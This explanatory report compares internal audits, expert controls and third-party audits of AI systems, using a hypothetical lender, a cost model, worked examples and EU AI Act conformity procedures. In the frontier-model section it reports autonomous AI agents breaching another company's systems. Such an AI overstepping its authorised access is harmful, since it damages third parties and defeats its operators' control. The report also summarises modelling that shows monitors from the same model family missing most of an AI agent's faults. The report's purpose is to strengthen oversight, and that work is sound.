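# Choosing between third-party audits, expert controls and internal audits of AI systems

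## What an AI audit is and who can carry it out

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor reaches a conclusion based on evidence and reports it. Auditors have long done this for company accounts, and inspectors do much the same for nursing homes and children's toys, but the practice is still new for AI. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the usual reasons for ordering an audit: to test compliance with the law, to see whether a technology qualifies for a certificate, to check its maker's claims, to monitor an organisation's own practices, or to find vulnerabilities.

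A company can have an AI system examined by its own audit department (internal audit), by specialists who test the system itself (expert control), or by a body independent of the company (third-party audit). The right choice depends on how much harm the system could do, who has to trust the result, what the examiner can see and who pays.

### The parts of an audit

The example here is an invented lender that uses a model to score every loan applicant and refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. Most of the terms for describing an audit of this lender come from ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an international standard.

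The *object* is whatever the auditor examines. At the lender, it might be the model alone or the staff and procedures that manage it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) rightly treats these as separate audits, because a model can be good or poor however carefully the department is run. The *criteria* are the requirements the auditor checks the object against, such as lending law, the lender's own policy, a contract term or an advertising claim. *Evidence* consists of verifiable records, statements and test results. Auditors normally examine only a sample of these because time and money are limited. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach findings, then weighs the findings together to reach a *conclusion*.

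The *examiner* is the person or body that carries out the audit. The *reader* is anyone who will rely on its conclusion, who may not be the person who ordered it. A rejected loan applicant, a regulator or an investor buying the lender's loans may have more at stake than the manager who signed the contract.

The reader wants assurance, which here means justified confidence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines assurance as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence about some matter when compared with established criteria. We add "justified" because a statement can increase confidence without warranting it. Auditors usually grade their assurance as "limited" or "reasonable".

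Audit criteria are harder to settle than they seem. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, describes a case at Upstart, a lending company under a fair-lending monitor. The monitor and the company were trying to determine whether there was a workable model that was as accurate as a baseline model but had less disparate impact, meaning a smaller gap in outcomes between groups of applicants. They reached an impasse over the method because they disagreed about how the measurements should account for statistical uncertainty. They needed to agree beforehand on what "equally accurate" meant, and more data would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

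### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People use "audit" loosely for several related exercises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them. An *evaluation* measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it. A *verification* checks whether a particular claim is true. An *assessment* involves either or both, and an *audit* is an assessment whose purpose is to give assurance. If the lender's data scientists find that the model misjudges one borrower in ten, they have done an evaluation. Their finding can serve as audit evidence once an auditor compares it with a requirement, such as no more than one in twelve, and is accountable to someone for the conclusion.

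Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, instead define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. They exclude studies of prototype algorithms that don't represent any system in use. They also require the auditor to be operationally distinct from the engineers, so data scientists' routine tests of their own model would not qualify.

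An *impact assessment* is more open-ended. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), it covers the wider effects of using a system and the trade-offs behind the decision to use it, and the organisation under assessment usually carries it out itself. The lender might ask what happens to a neighbourhood where most applications are rejected, and no rule sets a pass mark for the answer. *Certification* comes after an audit, when a body attests, based on that audit, that the auditee meets a standard. People who see only the certificate seldom learn how the auditor reached that conclusion.

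Readers therefore learn little from labels alone, and Bogen proposes placing each exercise along two dimensions. One is the scope of inquiry, which can be exploratory, structured, focused or specific, from broadest to narrowest. At the lender, interviewing refused applicants about what went wrong would be exploratory, and working through a published catalogue of harms would be structured. A focused inquiry would investigate a single harm, such as worse treatment of women, with any useful method. A specific one would calculate a defined figure, such as the ratio of women's approval rate to men's. If the lender approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, that ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold commonly used in US employment cases.

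Bogen's other dimension is independence, which has three rough degrees from low to high, depending on how much control the examined organisation has over the exercise and the framing of its results. The two dimensions vary separately. The lender's own analyst can compute 0.75 as easily as a university can, so a precise number does not show that the examiner was independent. Precision does not guarantee relevance either, since a narrow test misses every harm outside it. Exploratory work has the opposite weakness of giving the organisation wide latitude to avoid awkward topics. Strictly, it is not yet an audit, because it has no criteria, but it is often how an auditor finds out which criteria are needed. Birhane and colleagues make the discovery of harms the first stage of the audit process, before choosing standards, analysing performance and communicating the results.

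### The three arrangements at one lender

An internal audit is done by a function inside the lender that is separate from the teams it examines and reports to the board. Its auditors would mostly look at how the lender runs the model, including whether someone with authority approved it, whether it was tested again after the cut-off moved, and who read the complaints. They would compare a sample of files with policy and report the results directly to the board, without going through the managers who own the model.

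In an expert control, qualified specialists from inside or outside the lender examine the model itself. They would check whether scores still predict default among recent borrowers, look for variables that stand in for ethnicity, and read a batch of refusals to see if they make sense. Their report goes to the model's owner, who can repair it, or to the head of risk, who may be able to block it. The specialists are not auditing, even when they work alongside auditors. Under ISO's guidelines, an audit team can draw on a technical expert who supplies knowledge but "does not act as an auditor". The specialists may well find more errors than any audit would, but they give outsiders less assurance if nobody fixed the criteria in advance or reported a conclusion to anyone beyond management.

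A third-party audit would test the lender against criteria that matter to outsiders, such as the law, a recognised standard or a public promise that the model treats men and women alike. The report is for the regulator, investors or the public, although under the contract it may go to the lender first.

Auditors also use an older classification, based on who conducts the audit. In ISO's terms, a *first-party* audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone conduct on its behalf, so an outside firm that staffs the lender's internal audit department is still doing first-party work. A *second-party* audit is conducted by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. If the lender bought its model from a software vendor and sent people to inspect the vendor, that would be a second-party audit. A *third-party* audit is conducted by an independent auditing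 organisation, such as a certification body or government agency. Expert control is not a separate category in this classification, because specialists can work for any of these parties.

### The quarrel over "internal" and "external"

The meanings of "internal" and "external" are less settled. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have a yearly audit by what it calls independent auditors. Birhane and colleagues class those auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform they examine. Cen and Alur class them as external and reserve "third-party" for auditors not hired by the organisation they audit, such as regulators and journalists. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, class an organisation's own audit team as internal and any independent outside body as external.

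| | The lender's own audit staff | A firm the lender hires | A body the lender did not hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| Usage adopted here | internal audit | third-party audit | third-party audit |

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are confusing. Some people would call a hired consultant's work a third-party audit but would not consider it external oversight, because of who pays the consultant.

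Birhane and colleagues have a serious reason for their choice, since whoever selects and pays an auditor has influence over the auditor, whatever the law calls the arrangement. But they use one term for both a salaried employee and an outside firm, which differ in what they can see and in who will believe them. From here on, "internal audit" means an audit by part of the organisation itself, and "third-party audit" means one by a body independent of the auditee, even if the auditee pays. An audit by a customer is a second-party audit and falls under neither term. A definition should leave open whether payment has compromised a particular auditor, because that depends on the facts of the case.

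### The three lines

Organisations usually use the three-lines model to describe who checks whom internally. At the lender, the first line is the credit team, which builds and runs the AI model and owns its risks. The second line is the risk function, which advises, monitors and challenges the credit team. In-house expert control normally belongs in this line. The third line is internal audit. Outside auditors are separate from all three lines and add to what the board learns from within the organisation. The lines describe roles rather than departments, and the people in them work at the same time.

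Internal audit is set apart by its accountability to the board. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and can meet the executive without management present. The auditors have unrestricted access to people and data. Second-line specialists may also report to the board, but the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management" because their advice informs management's decisions.

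The lender can easily lose this separation by asking its head of internal audit to run model validation as well, because internal audit can then no longer vouch for the validation. The current version of the Three Lines Model replaced the earlier paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. It calls for safeguards whenever a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties. The accountant Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision otherwise left the core structure unchanged.

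The three lines of defence model is popular, but the evidence for it is poor. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2021 survey in which 88 per cent of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations used it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research he did find concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the finding is a measure of opinion. Critics also say that second-line staff are too close to the people chasing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. Schuett still thinks AI companies could benefit from the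 model, depending on how they put it into practice. That seems fair, but it means that a company's adoption of the model is only weak evidence that anyone is checking its work.

### Independence, access and competence

These criticisms concern three properties by which every arrangement can be judged. *Independence* means that the auditee does not control what the examiner examines, how they judge it or what they report. *Access* is what the examiner can see, which ranges from the system's inputs and outputs alone to its internals and the company's records. It depends partly on what the auditee has recorded. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation, which requires documents, logs and traceable data even where nobody can explain the model's reasoning. A lender that kept no record of the models it rejected cannot show an auditor why it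 rejected them. *Competence*, in ISO's definition, is the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. For a loan-scoring model, the knowledge includes statistics, credit, lending law and auditing, and few people have all four.

An arrangement can be weak in one of these properties for the same reason that it is strong in another. Suppose a consumer group suspects the lender of marking down applicants from certain districts. It submits pairs of test applications that differ only in the address, and applications from one set of districts consistently score lower. The group is independent of the lender, so people have good reason to believe the result. But it has no repayment records, so it cannot tell whether the model would predict default just as accurately without the address. The lender's internal auditors could have someone refit the model without the address to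 find out. If they then reported no problem, a refused applicant would have little reason to believe them, and would probably never see the report, since organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders.

Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem at the companies that build the most capable AI models, where insiders have access but lack credibility, and outsiders without conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk. The lender could open its records to the consumer group, but it would want a contract first, and the contract might let it narrow the questions or approve the text before publication. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit for HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as a warning of what can happen when the audited company handles publication of hired consultants' work. Competence can also conflict with independence, because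 the people best able to find a fault in the lender's model may be the ones who built it.

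## Choosing the arrangement that fits the application

No arrangement is strong in independence, access and competence at once, so whoever orders an audit has to decide which of these the application needs most. Eight questions are enough to decide most cases. Those about harm, reliance and self-interest come first because the answers determine how much independence the audit needs. The other answers determine whether an outsider can do the work, and at what price. If a statute prescribes the arrangement, the questions only help to decide what to add to it.

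### Eight questions in order

The choice depends first on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant can still grant the loan, but a hospital cannot undo a death. If the harm is small and reversible, internal audit or a specialist's check is usually enough, because complaints will reveal many of the remaining faults while someone can still fix them. If the harm is severe or permanent, complaints come too late, so the organisation should add an outside examination before it puts the system into use.

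Governments have mostly followed this logic. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies took a larger part where a failure could badly hurt third parties, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive and where auditors had to handle sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The comparison is evidence of what governments chose, but it did not measure how well any regime worked.

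The choice of arrangement depends on who has to rely on the result. An internal report will usually do for the managers who ordered the audit, because they can question the examiner and read the files, but outsiders can do neither. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accordingly suggests certification by an accredited body where the supplier or customer trades extensively across borders, or where the risks of non-compliance are high. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aeroplane because of the laws and institutions behind aviation safety, and the manufacturer's publicity would be no substitute.

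The choice also depends on whether the organisation gains from a favourable finding, which can differ from fault to fault. A lender loses money when its model approves people who then default, so its own staff will probably look hard for that fault. It has less reason to look for creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses, because those applicants' losses never appear in its accounts. An internal audit therefore suits the search for bad approvals, while a third-party audit suits the search for unfair refusals by the same model. An outside firm that the lender selects and pays also has a stake in the finding, though usually a smaller one.

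Where there is an agreed test, two competent examiners should reach the same answer, which leaves a paid auditor little room to be lenient. Stein and colleagues accept auditors chosen by the auditee only where the risks are well understood and the testing is standardised. Where there is no agreed test, expert control should come first, because specialists can work out what to measure without having to certify anything. A third-party audit is still possible, but readers then need to know its scope and method in detail, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. The audits also fell short in following a standard, and on the whole resembled evaluations more than formal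 audits.

The choice depends partly on whether an outsider can get the necessary access. If the relevant evidence is the model's internals or years of private records, and the organisation cannot safely share them, then people inside have to do the testing and an outsider can at best review their work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that in-house auditors also carry less risk of a leak than an outsourced team. Stein and colleagues would instead give work involving sensitive information to public bodies, whose staff can hold security clearances and whose access can rest on a legal mandate.

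An organisation partly chooses how much access to give auditors, so refusing access shouldn't get it a lighter audit. Some outsiders can also audit without access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data or computing power may make important audits possible even when companies resist opening their models. For example, the consumer group that sends the lender paired applications could detect a much smaller difference between districts with five thousand pairs than with fifty.

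The choice of arrangement depends partly on how fast the system changes. If engineers retrain a model every week, a yearly audit will usually describe a version that is no longer in use. Internal audits and automated monitoring suit such a system better, with a third party examining how the organisation approves changes. A stable system suits a third-party certificate, provided the audit happens early enough. Verma and colleagues warn that when external auditors arrive after deployment, remedies come late and harm can spread in the meantime. Internal auditors can visit more often, but each visit takes up developers' time.

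The choice depends partly on whether competent auditors are available. They probably are for a common type of credit model. For a new kind of system, the few people who understand it may all work for its developer, and an outside firm without that knowledge will produce a report that looks independent but is based on very little testing. An expert control is better in that case because it doesn't offer assurance to outsiders. The organisation can also hire specialists to work under an outside lead auditor, which provides the expertise and keeps the conclusion independent.

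The last consideration is the cost of the audit, which includes fees, the time staff spend preparing documents and answering questions, and any delay to the launch. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise US agencies to build on existing assessment programmes and their results where they can, which avoids repeating the same tests. Cost should be used to choose between arrangements that would work, because a buyer who starts with it will choose the cheapest report, whether or not the examiner was able to find problems.

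### A rough cost model

A simple formula helps to weigh the price of an audit against the harm it might prevent:

Expected cost = *C* + *qH*(1 − *ar*)

Here *C* is the cost of the audit, *q* is the chance that the system has a serious fault, and *H* is the harm if nobody corrects it. The chance that the audit finds the fault is *a*, and *r* is the chance that the auditor reports the finding and someone acts on it. The product *ar* is the share of serious faults that are corrected because of the audit. The figures below are illustrative and assume that *q* is 0.1.

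| Arrangement | *C* | *a* | *r* | Faults caught and acted on | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | – | – | 0% | 0.1*H* |
| Internal audit | $50,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | $50,000 + 0.06*H* |
| Third-party audit | $250,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | $250,000 + 0.046*H* |
| Both, failing independently | $300,000 | – | – | 72.4% | $300,000 + 0.0276*H* |

Internal auditors find more problems than a third party because they see more, but half of what they find is never corrected, while the third party gets most of its findings corrected. Choosing the third party over internal audit costs an extra $200,000 and reduces the expected harm by 0.014*H*, so it is worth the money once *H* exceeds about $14.3 million. If *H* is $5 million, internal audit has the lower expected cost, at $350,000 against $480,000. If *H* is $50 million, the third party does, at $2.55 million against $3.05 million.

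Poor access can reverse this result. If the auditee withholds records and the outsider's *a* falls to 0.4, the third-party audit corrects only 36 per cent of serious faults. It then costs more than internal audit and achieves less, so internal audit is the better choice at every value of *H*. A board can also reverse the result cheaply by following up internal findings more thoroughly. If this raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.7, internal audit corrects 56 per cent of serious faults and is the better choice however large the harm.

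An organisation can use both internal and third-party audits. Internal audit misses 60 per cent of serious faults and the third party misses 46 per cent. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.46, or 27.6 per cent, which leaves 72.4 per cent caught and acted on. Adding a third-party audit to an existing internal audit is worth the cost once *H* exceeds about $7.7 million, whereas replacing the internal audit is justified only above $14.3 million. On these figures, no audit is worth its cost when *H* is below $1.25 million, internal audit alone is best from there to $7.7 million, and both together are best above that, so a third-party audit alone is never the cheapest option. Even a third-party auditor with poor access, who would not be worth using as a replacement, is worth adding once *H* exceeds $11.6 million.

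The combined figure depends heavily on how independent the two audits are. If the outsider runs no tests and only reads the insiders' results, it finds only faults they also found. With *a* and *r* unchanged, the two audits together then correct 67 per cent. The outsider still helps a good deal, because it gets action on findings that management had ignored. But if management hands over only the findings it has already dealt with, the combined figure drops to 40 per cent and the $250,000 buys nothing.

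More generally, two auditors may fail together because both trust the same data or share an assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for this. If one auditor lets a fault through with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that the fault gets past both is

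*xy* + ρ√(*x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*))

With the miss rates of 0.6 and 0.46 above and a correlation of 0.5 between misses, about 40 per cent of serious faults go undetected, and the harm needed to justify adding the third party rises from $7.7 million to $12.4 million.

Measurements of such overlap are rare. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports one from a neighbouring field, in which two AI models audited software for defects. With full guidance, one model found 25 defects that were not publicly known and the other found 26, with 18 in common. All the audits in the study found 51 such defects in total. Two independent auditors who each found about half of those would be expected to share roughly 13, so the models overlapped more than chance would explain. Together they still found 33 defects, seven more than the better model found alone.

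Overlap matters most when AI does the auditing. Ghanem and Al-Bander model an outside firm that checks an AI agent with a system from the same model family. In the worst case, the firm catches and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults the agent missed. An internal team using different technology catches and reports 51.6 per cent. These percentages follow from assumed parameters, so only their ordering deserves much weight, but it is a reason not to assume that every outside auditor provides an independent check.

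The same caution applies to the $14.3 million threshold. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team has a 0.6 chance of reporting a fault it has caught, and a paid outsider 0.9. Replacing the 0.5 used here for internal audit with their 0.6 raises the threshold to $33.3 million. Nobody has measured these values well. The formula is useful for finding out which assumption a decision depends on, but a company that enters precise-looking estimates and reports the result to its board has misunderstood it.

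### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but developers may be more careful when they expect an outsider to check their work. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this as a game in which a vendor decides how much to spend on reducing harm, knowing that independent audits and penalties may follow. If the prospect of a third-party audit reduced *q* from 0.1 to 0.08, and internal audit had no such effect, replacing internal audit with a third-party audit would become profitable at $8.6 million instead of $14.3 million.

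Audits can also make people careless. Managers who expect the auditor to find every fault may cut their own testing, and users may stop questioning a certified system. If that raised *q* to 0.12 under the third-party audit, the threshold would rise to about $42 million. Brundage and colleagues point to a similar problem in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. A narrow audit with a reassuring title could do more harm than good.

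Public trust has value that *H* does not include. If ten hospitals would each spend $40,000 checking the same product, one $250,000 audit that all of them accept would save $150,000, even if it prevented no injuries. Patients might also agree to a system they would otherwise refuse. This is a benefit only if the audit deserves their trust, so it should count for little where *a* is low.

Another omission is who bears the harm. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, and enters only its own losses as *H*, will not prefer the third party until the total harm reaches $143 million. The company would have calculated correctly, but its choice would be bad for everyone else. This is the main economic argument for letting someone other than the company decide whether an outside audit takes place.

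*C* should include the cost of delay, which is easy to forget. If a month's wait costs the company $200,000, the threshold doubles to $28.6 million. The threshold doesn't account for false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an auditor in their model can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging everything, so a buyer should ask how often an auditor's past findings turned out to be wrong.

### Four applications

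**An internal document-search tool.** A company gives its staff an AI tool that finds and summarises internal documents. A bad answer wastes time, but the employee can open the document and see the mistake. Only the company relies on the tool, so it has nothing to gain from a biased evaluation. Its specialists can write a few hundred queries with known answers and rerun them after every update. With *H* at $500,000, even a separate $50,000 internal audit costs more than it saves, so a few days of expert control are enough, and internal audit can cover the tool in its ordinary review of information systems. Access rights are the exception, because if the tool indexes salary or medical files, one wrong permission could expose them to all staff. In that case, a security specialist should try to get at the files before launch.

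A hospital triage model ranks emergency patients by urgency. An error can kill someone, and the patient neither chose the system nor can check it. The vendor gains from a favourable finding, and so may the hospital, if it bought the system to shorten its queues. Analysts can partly test the model by comparing its scores with what later happened to patients, but someone must first make a medical and ethical judgement about how many urgent cases it may miss. Outsiders need patient records, which they can examine on the hospital's premises.

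Given these answers, the hospital should use all three arrangements. Clinicians and statisticians should test the model on the hospital's own patients, because good results elsewhere may not carry over. A third party independent of both vendor and hospital should examine the evidence before use, whether or not medical-device law requires it. Internal audit should check that staff report errors and that nobody installs a new version without repeating the tests. Using the figures above and an *H* of $50 million, the expected cost is $1.68 million with internal and third-party audits together and $3.05 million with internal audit alone.

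A **hiring filter** rejects job applications before anyone reads them. Each rejection does less harm than a triage error, but there may be thousands. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so complaints will not expose the fault. The employer has an interest in a finding of no discrimination. Unlike the hospital, it can offer an outsider a familiar test, which is to compare selection rates between groups. This test requires the filter's decisions and the applicants' characteristics, but not the model's internals.

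A third-party audit of a hiring filter is desirable and fairly cheap, and New York City already requires an independent bias audit of such tools. But equal selection rates across groups don't show that the filter picks good employees, since a filter that rejected people at random could also pass. The employer also needs an expert control to test whether the filter's scores predict performance at work, and an internal check each time the vendor changes the model.

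**For a frontier model**, the answers conflict. The harm could be severe and fall on people who never dealt with the developer. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another company. Governments and customers have to rely on safety claims that the developer profits from. All of this favours an outsider. But there are few agreed tests, the evidence is commercially and sometimes militarily sensitive, the systems change within weeks, and qualified auditors are scarce.

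No single arrangement satisfies these demands, so it makes sense to divide the work. Internal auditors can follow daily changes and decisions, specialists can test for particular dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and a third party can gather its own evidence to check the developer's claims. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to the model's internals, and that private auditors under public oversight do most of the governance audits, security audits and tests of outputs.

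Money is a smaller obstacle than finding an auditor with enough access and skill to bring *a* close to 0.6, which a developer cannot simply buy. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one lasting months costs $1 million or more, and continuous examination costs several million dollars a year. With the table's values of *a* and *r*, adding a $1 million audit to internal audit is worth the cost if *H* is at least about $31 million, and adding a $5 million audit is worth it if *H* is at least about $154 million. A serious failure in a model with hundreds of millions of users could exceed either figure.

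### Should internal assessment be the default?

BSA, a trade association of software companies, would instead make internal assessment the rule. In *Enhancing AI Accountability*, it opposes mandatory third-party audits until there are consensus-based international standards to audit against. It does not object to voluntary ones, and expects some companies to buy them for a commercial advantage.

BSA says that AI auditing is immature. Financial auditors follow settled accounting standards, and a public oversight board inspects and disciplines them. AI auditors are scarce and have few comparable standards and no comparable supervisor, so compulsory audits would be slow and of uneven quality. A company's own staff often know the product better than outside auditors do. They can also assess it while engineers are still designing it and report serious risks to management.

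BSA is also concerned about confidentiality, because an outside auditor may need trade secrets or large amounts of personal data, and every transfer creates another place from which someone could steal them. Audits would be hardest on small firms, which lack the money to prepare for an audit and hire the auditor, whereas existing staff can carry out an impact assessment. A regulator that suspects a problem can demand the company's assessments during an investigation.

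NTIA found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones and considered them appropriate for many organisations. Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly advised federal software buyers to accept suppliers' own declarations about secure development unless the risk called for second- or third-party attestation. Its reasons included cost and the protection of intellectual property.

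The lack of standards supports BSA's position less than BSA suggests, however. If there is no agreed way to test a triage model, the vendor's internal report is just as hard to compare with others as an outside auditor's. The outside auditor can at least say publicly that there is no agreed test. Confidentiality is a real concern, but Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms. BSA's argument is stronger for small firms, so long as their products can do only small harm. A dangerous triage model is just as dangerous when a ten-person company makes it, so a grant or a shared audit would be a better answer to the expense than an exemption.

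A regulator's power to demand assessments offers limited protection, because regulators usually investigate after something has gone wrong and would be reading documents written by the company under investigation.

The main objection to the default is the conflict of interest. NTIA concluded that self-assessments are unlikely to be sufficient, since organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and public trust depends on independence. Pentagon officials first argued for third-party cybersecurity auditors because contractors' declarations about their own compliance had failed, according to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Guidance for Assessing Compliance with Core Cybersecurity Publication* (2022). Even internal auditors acting in good faith may share the blind spots of the teams they review, which is partly why *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the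 use of AI by US government agencies, calls internal audit units necessary but not sufficient. It would reserve the most intensive central review for the systems with the greatest impact.

That is a better rule than a single default. Internal assessment is enough for the document-search tool and for much of the other software a company uses on itself. It is not enough when the people at risk are outside the organisation and never see the assessment. BSA told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. That may well be true, but patients and job applicants cannot rely on an assessment that has to stay private to be candid.

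## What the law requires in different applications, and what those audits have shown

Patients and job applicants can seldom insist on an outside audit of an AI system, so legislators sometimes require one. The EU AI Act is the broadest attempt to do so. Article 43 specifies who carries out the conformity assessment for each kind of high-risk AI system. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets legal requirements before anyone buys or uses it. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring and lending, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

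No provider has to comply with the high-risk requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only bought time. That is fair for the Annex III uses, because the same people will examine those systems as before, but the rules for products did change, mostly for the better.

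### Article 43 as a decision tree

A provider can find its procedure by answering four questions in order.

1. Is the system high-risk? It is if it serves one of the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under the law for that product. If neither applies, Article 43 requires nothing.
2. Does one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I cover it? These include the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, even if the system also serves an Annex III purpose.
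3. Is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control, which it does itself, and assessment by a notified body. Otherwise it needs the notified body.
4. Does it fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III? Then the provider uses internal control.

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Where standards are missing, the Commission can adopt *common specifications*, which have the same effect in the third question.

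| Application | Who examines it | Requirements start |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document-search tool | nobody | – |
| Loan-scoring model for individuals | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring filter | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | a notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | usually a notified body, under medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |

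Frontier models fall under separate rules, among them the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and, in the United States, Illinois's SB 315.

Providers of biometric systems cannot yet make the choice in the third question. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others are still in development. Unless they are ready in time, or the Commission adopts common specifications, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the testing company DEKRA describes itself as the first body authorised to do this work.

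A provider can normally choose any notified body, with two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The 2026 amendment added the second exception, which covers high-risk systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models and systems that form part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission appoints a notified body to carry it out on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays for it.

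Many existing systems will not have to be assessed for a while. If a system is already on the market when the requirements start, they apply only once its provider changes the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore buy a filter that went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without anyone having assessed it under the Act.

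### What internal control consists of

*Annex VI* sets out three checks that the provider carries out itself. Suppose a vendor sells the loan-scoring model from the earlier examples. It first verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products, complies with the Act. It then examines the model's technical documentation to assess whether the model meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it verifies that the actual development process and the plan for monitoring the model after sale are consistent with the documentation. If the documentation describes a test on recent borrowers but the engineers used data from 2019, the vendor should discover this in the last check.

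Annex VI does not specify who inside the company carries out the three checks. The engineers who built the model could do all of them, and nobody has to report to the board. Internal control is therefore weaker than internal audit as defined here, despite the similar name. A vendor can correct this weakness by assigning the checks to its internal auditors, or at least to specialists outside the product team.

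Under the notified-body procedure in Annex VII, an independent body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The body can obtain the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests. If other means are not enough, it can also ask for access to the trained model. Unlike internal control, Annex VII also provides for periodic return visits to check whether the provider still follows its own procedures.

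### The reasons for the split, and the objections

*Recital 125* in the Act's preamble supports self-assessment as a starting point. It limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers have experience in product safety, and the risks outside that field are different. This is a respectable argument, since a body that has spent decades testing lifts may not know whether a hiring filter treats older applicants fairly, and its certificate would reassure people without good reason.

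Under paragraph 6 of *Article 43*, the European Commission may also extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the remaining Annex III uses without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses the assessors, so they have a professional interest in third-party assessment. Their main argument, which does not depend on that interest, is that a single examination of the product is inconclusive because some AI systems change as they learn and others work in ways that nobody can fully inspect. An examiner also needs to know how the organisation reacts when the system's behaviour changes, and can only find out by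 coming back. Under internal control, the provider examines its organisation once and no outsider checks it later.

The split also fits poorly with the earlier case for outside audits of hiring filters. The certifiers' inexperience justifies it less well for these filters than for other systems, because comparing selection rates between groups requires no knowledge of product safety. New York City has required independent auditors to make that comparison since 2023.

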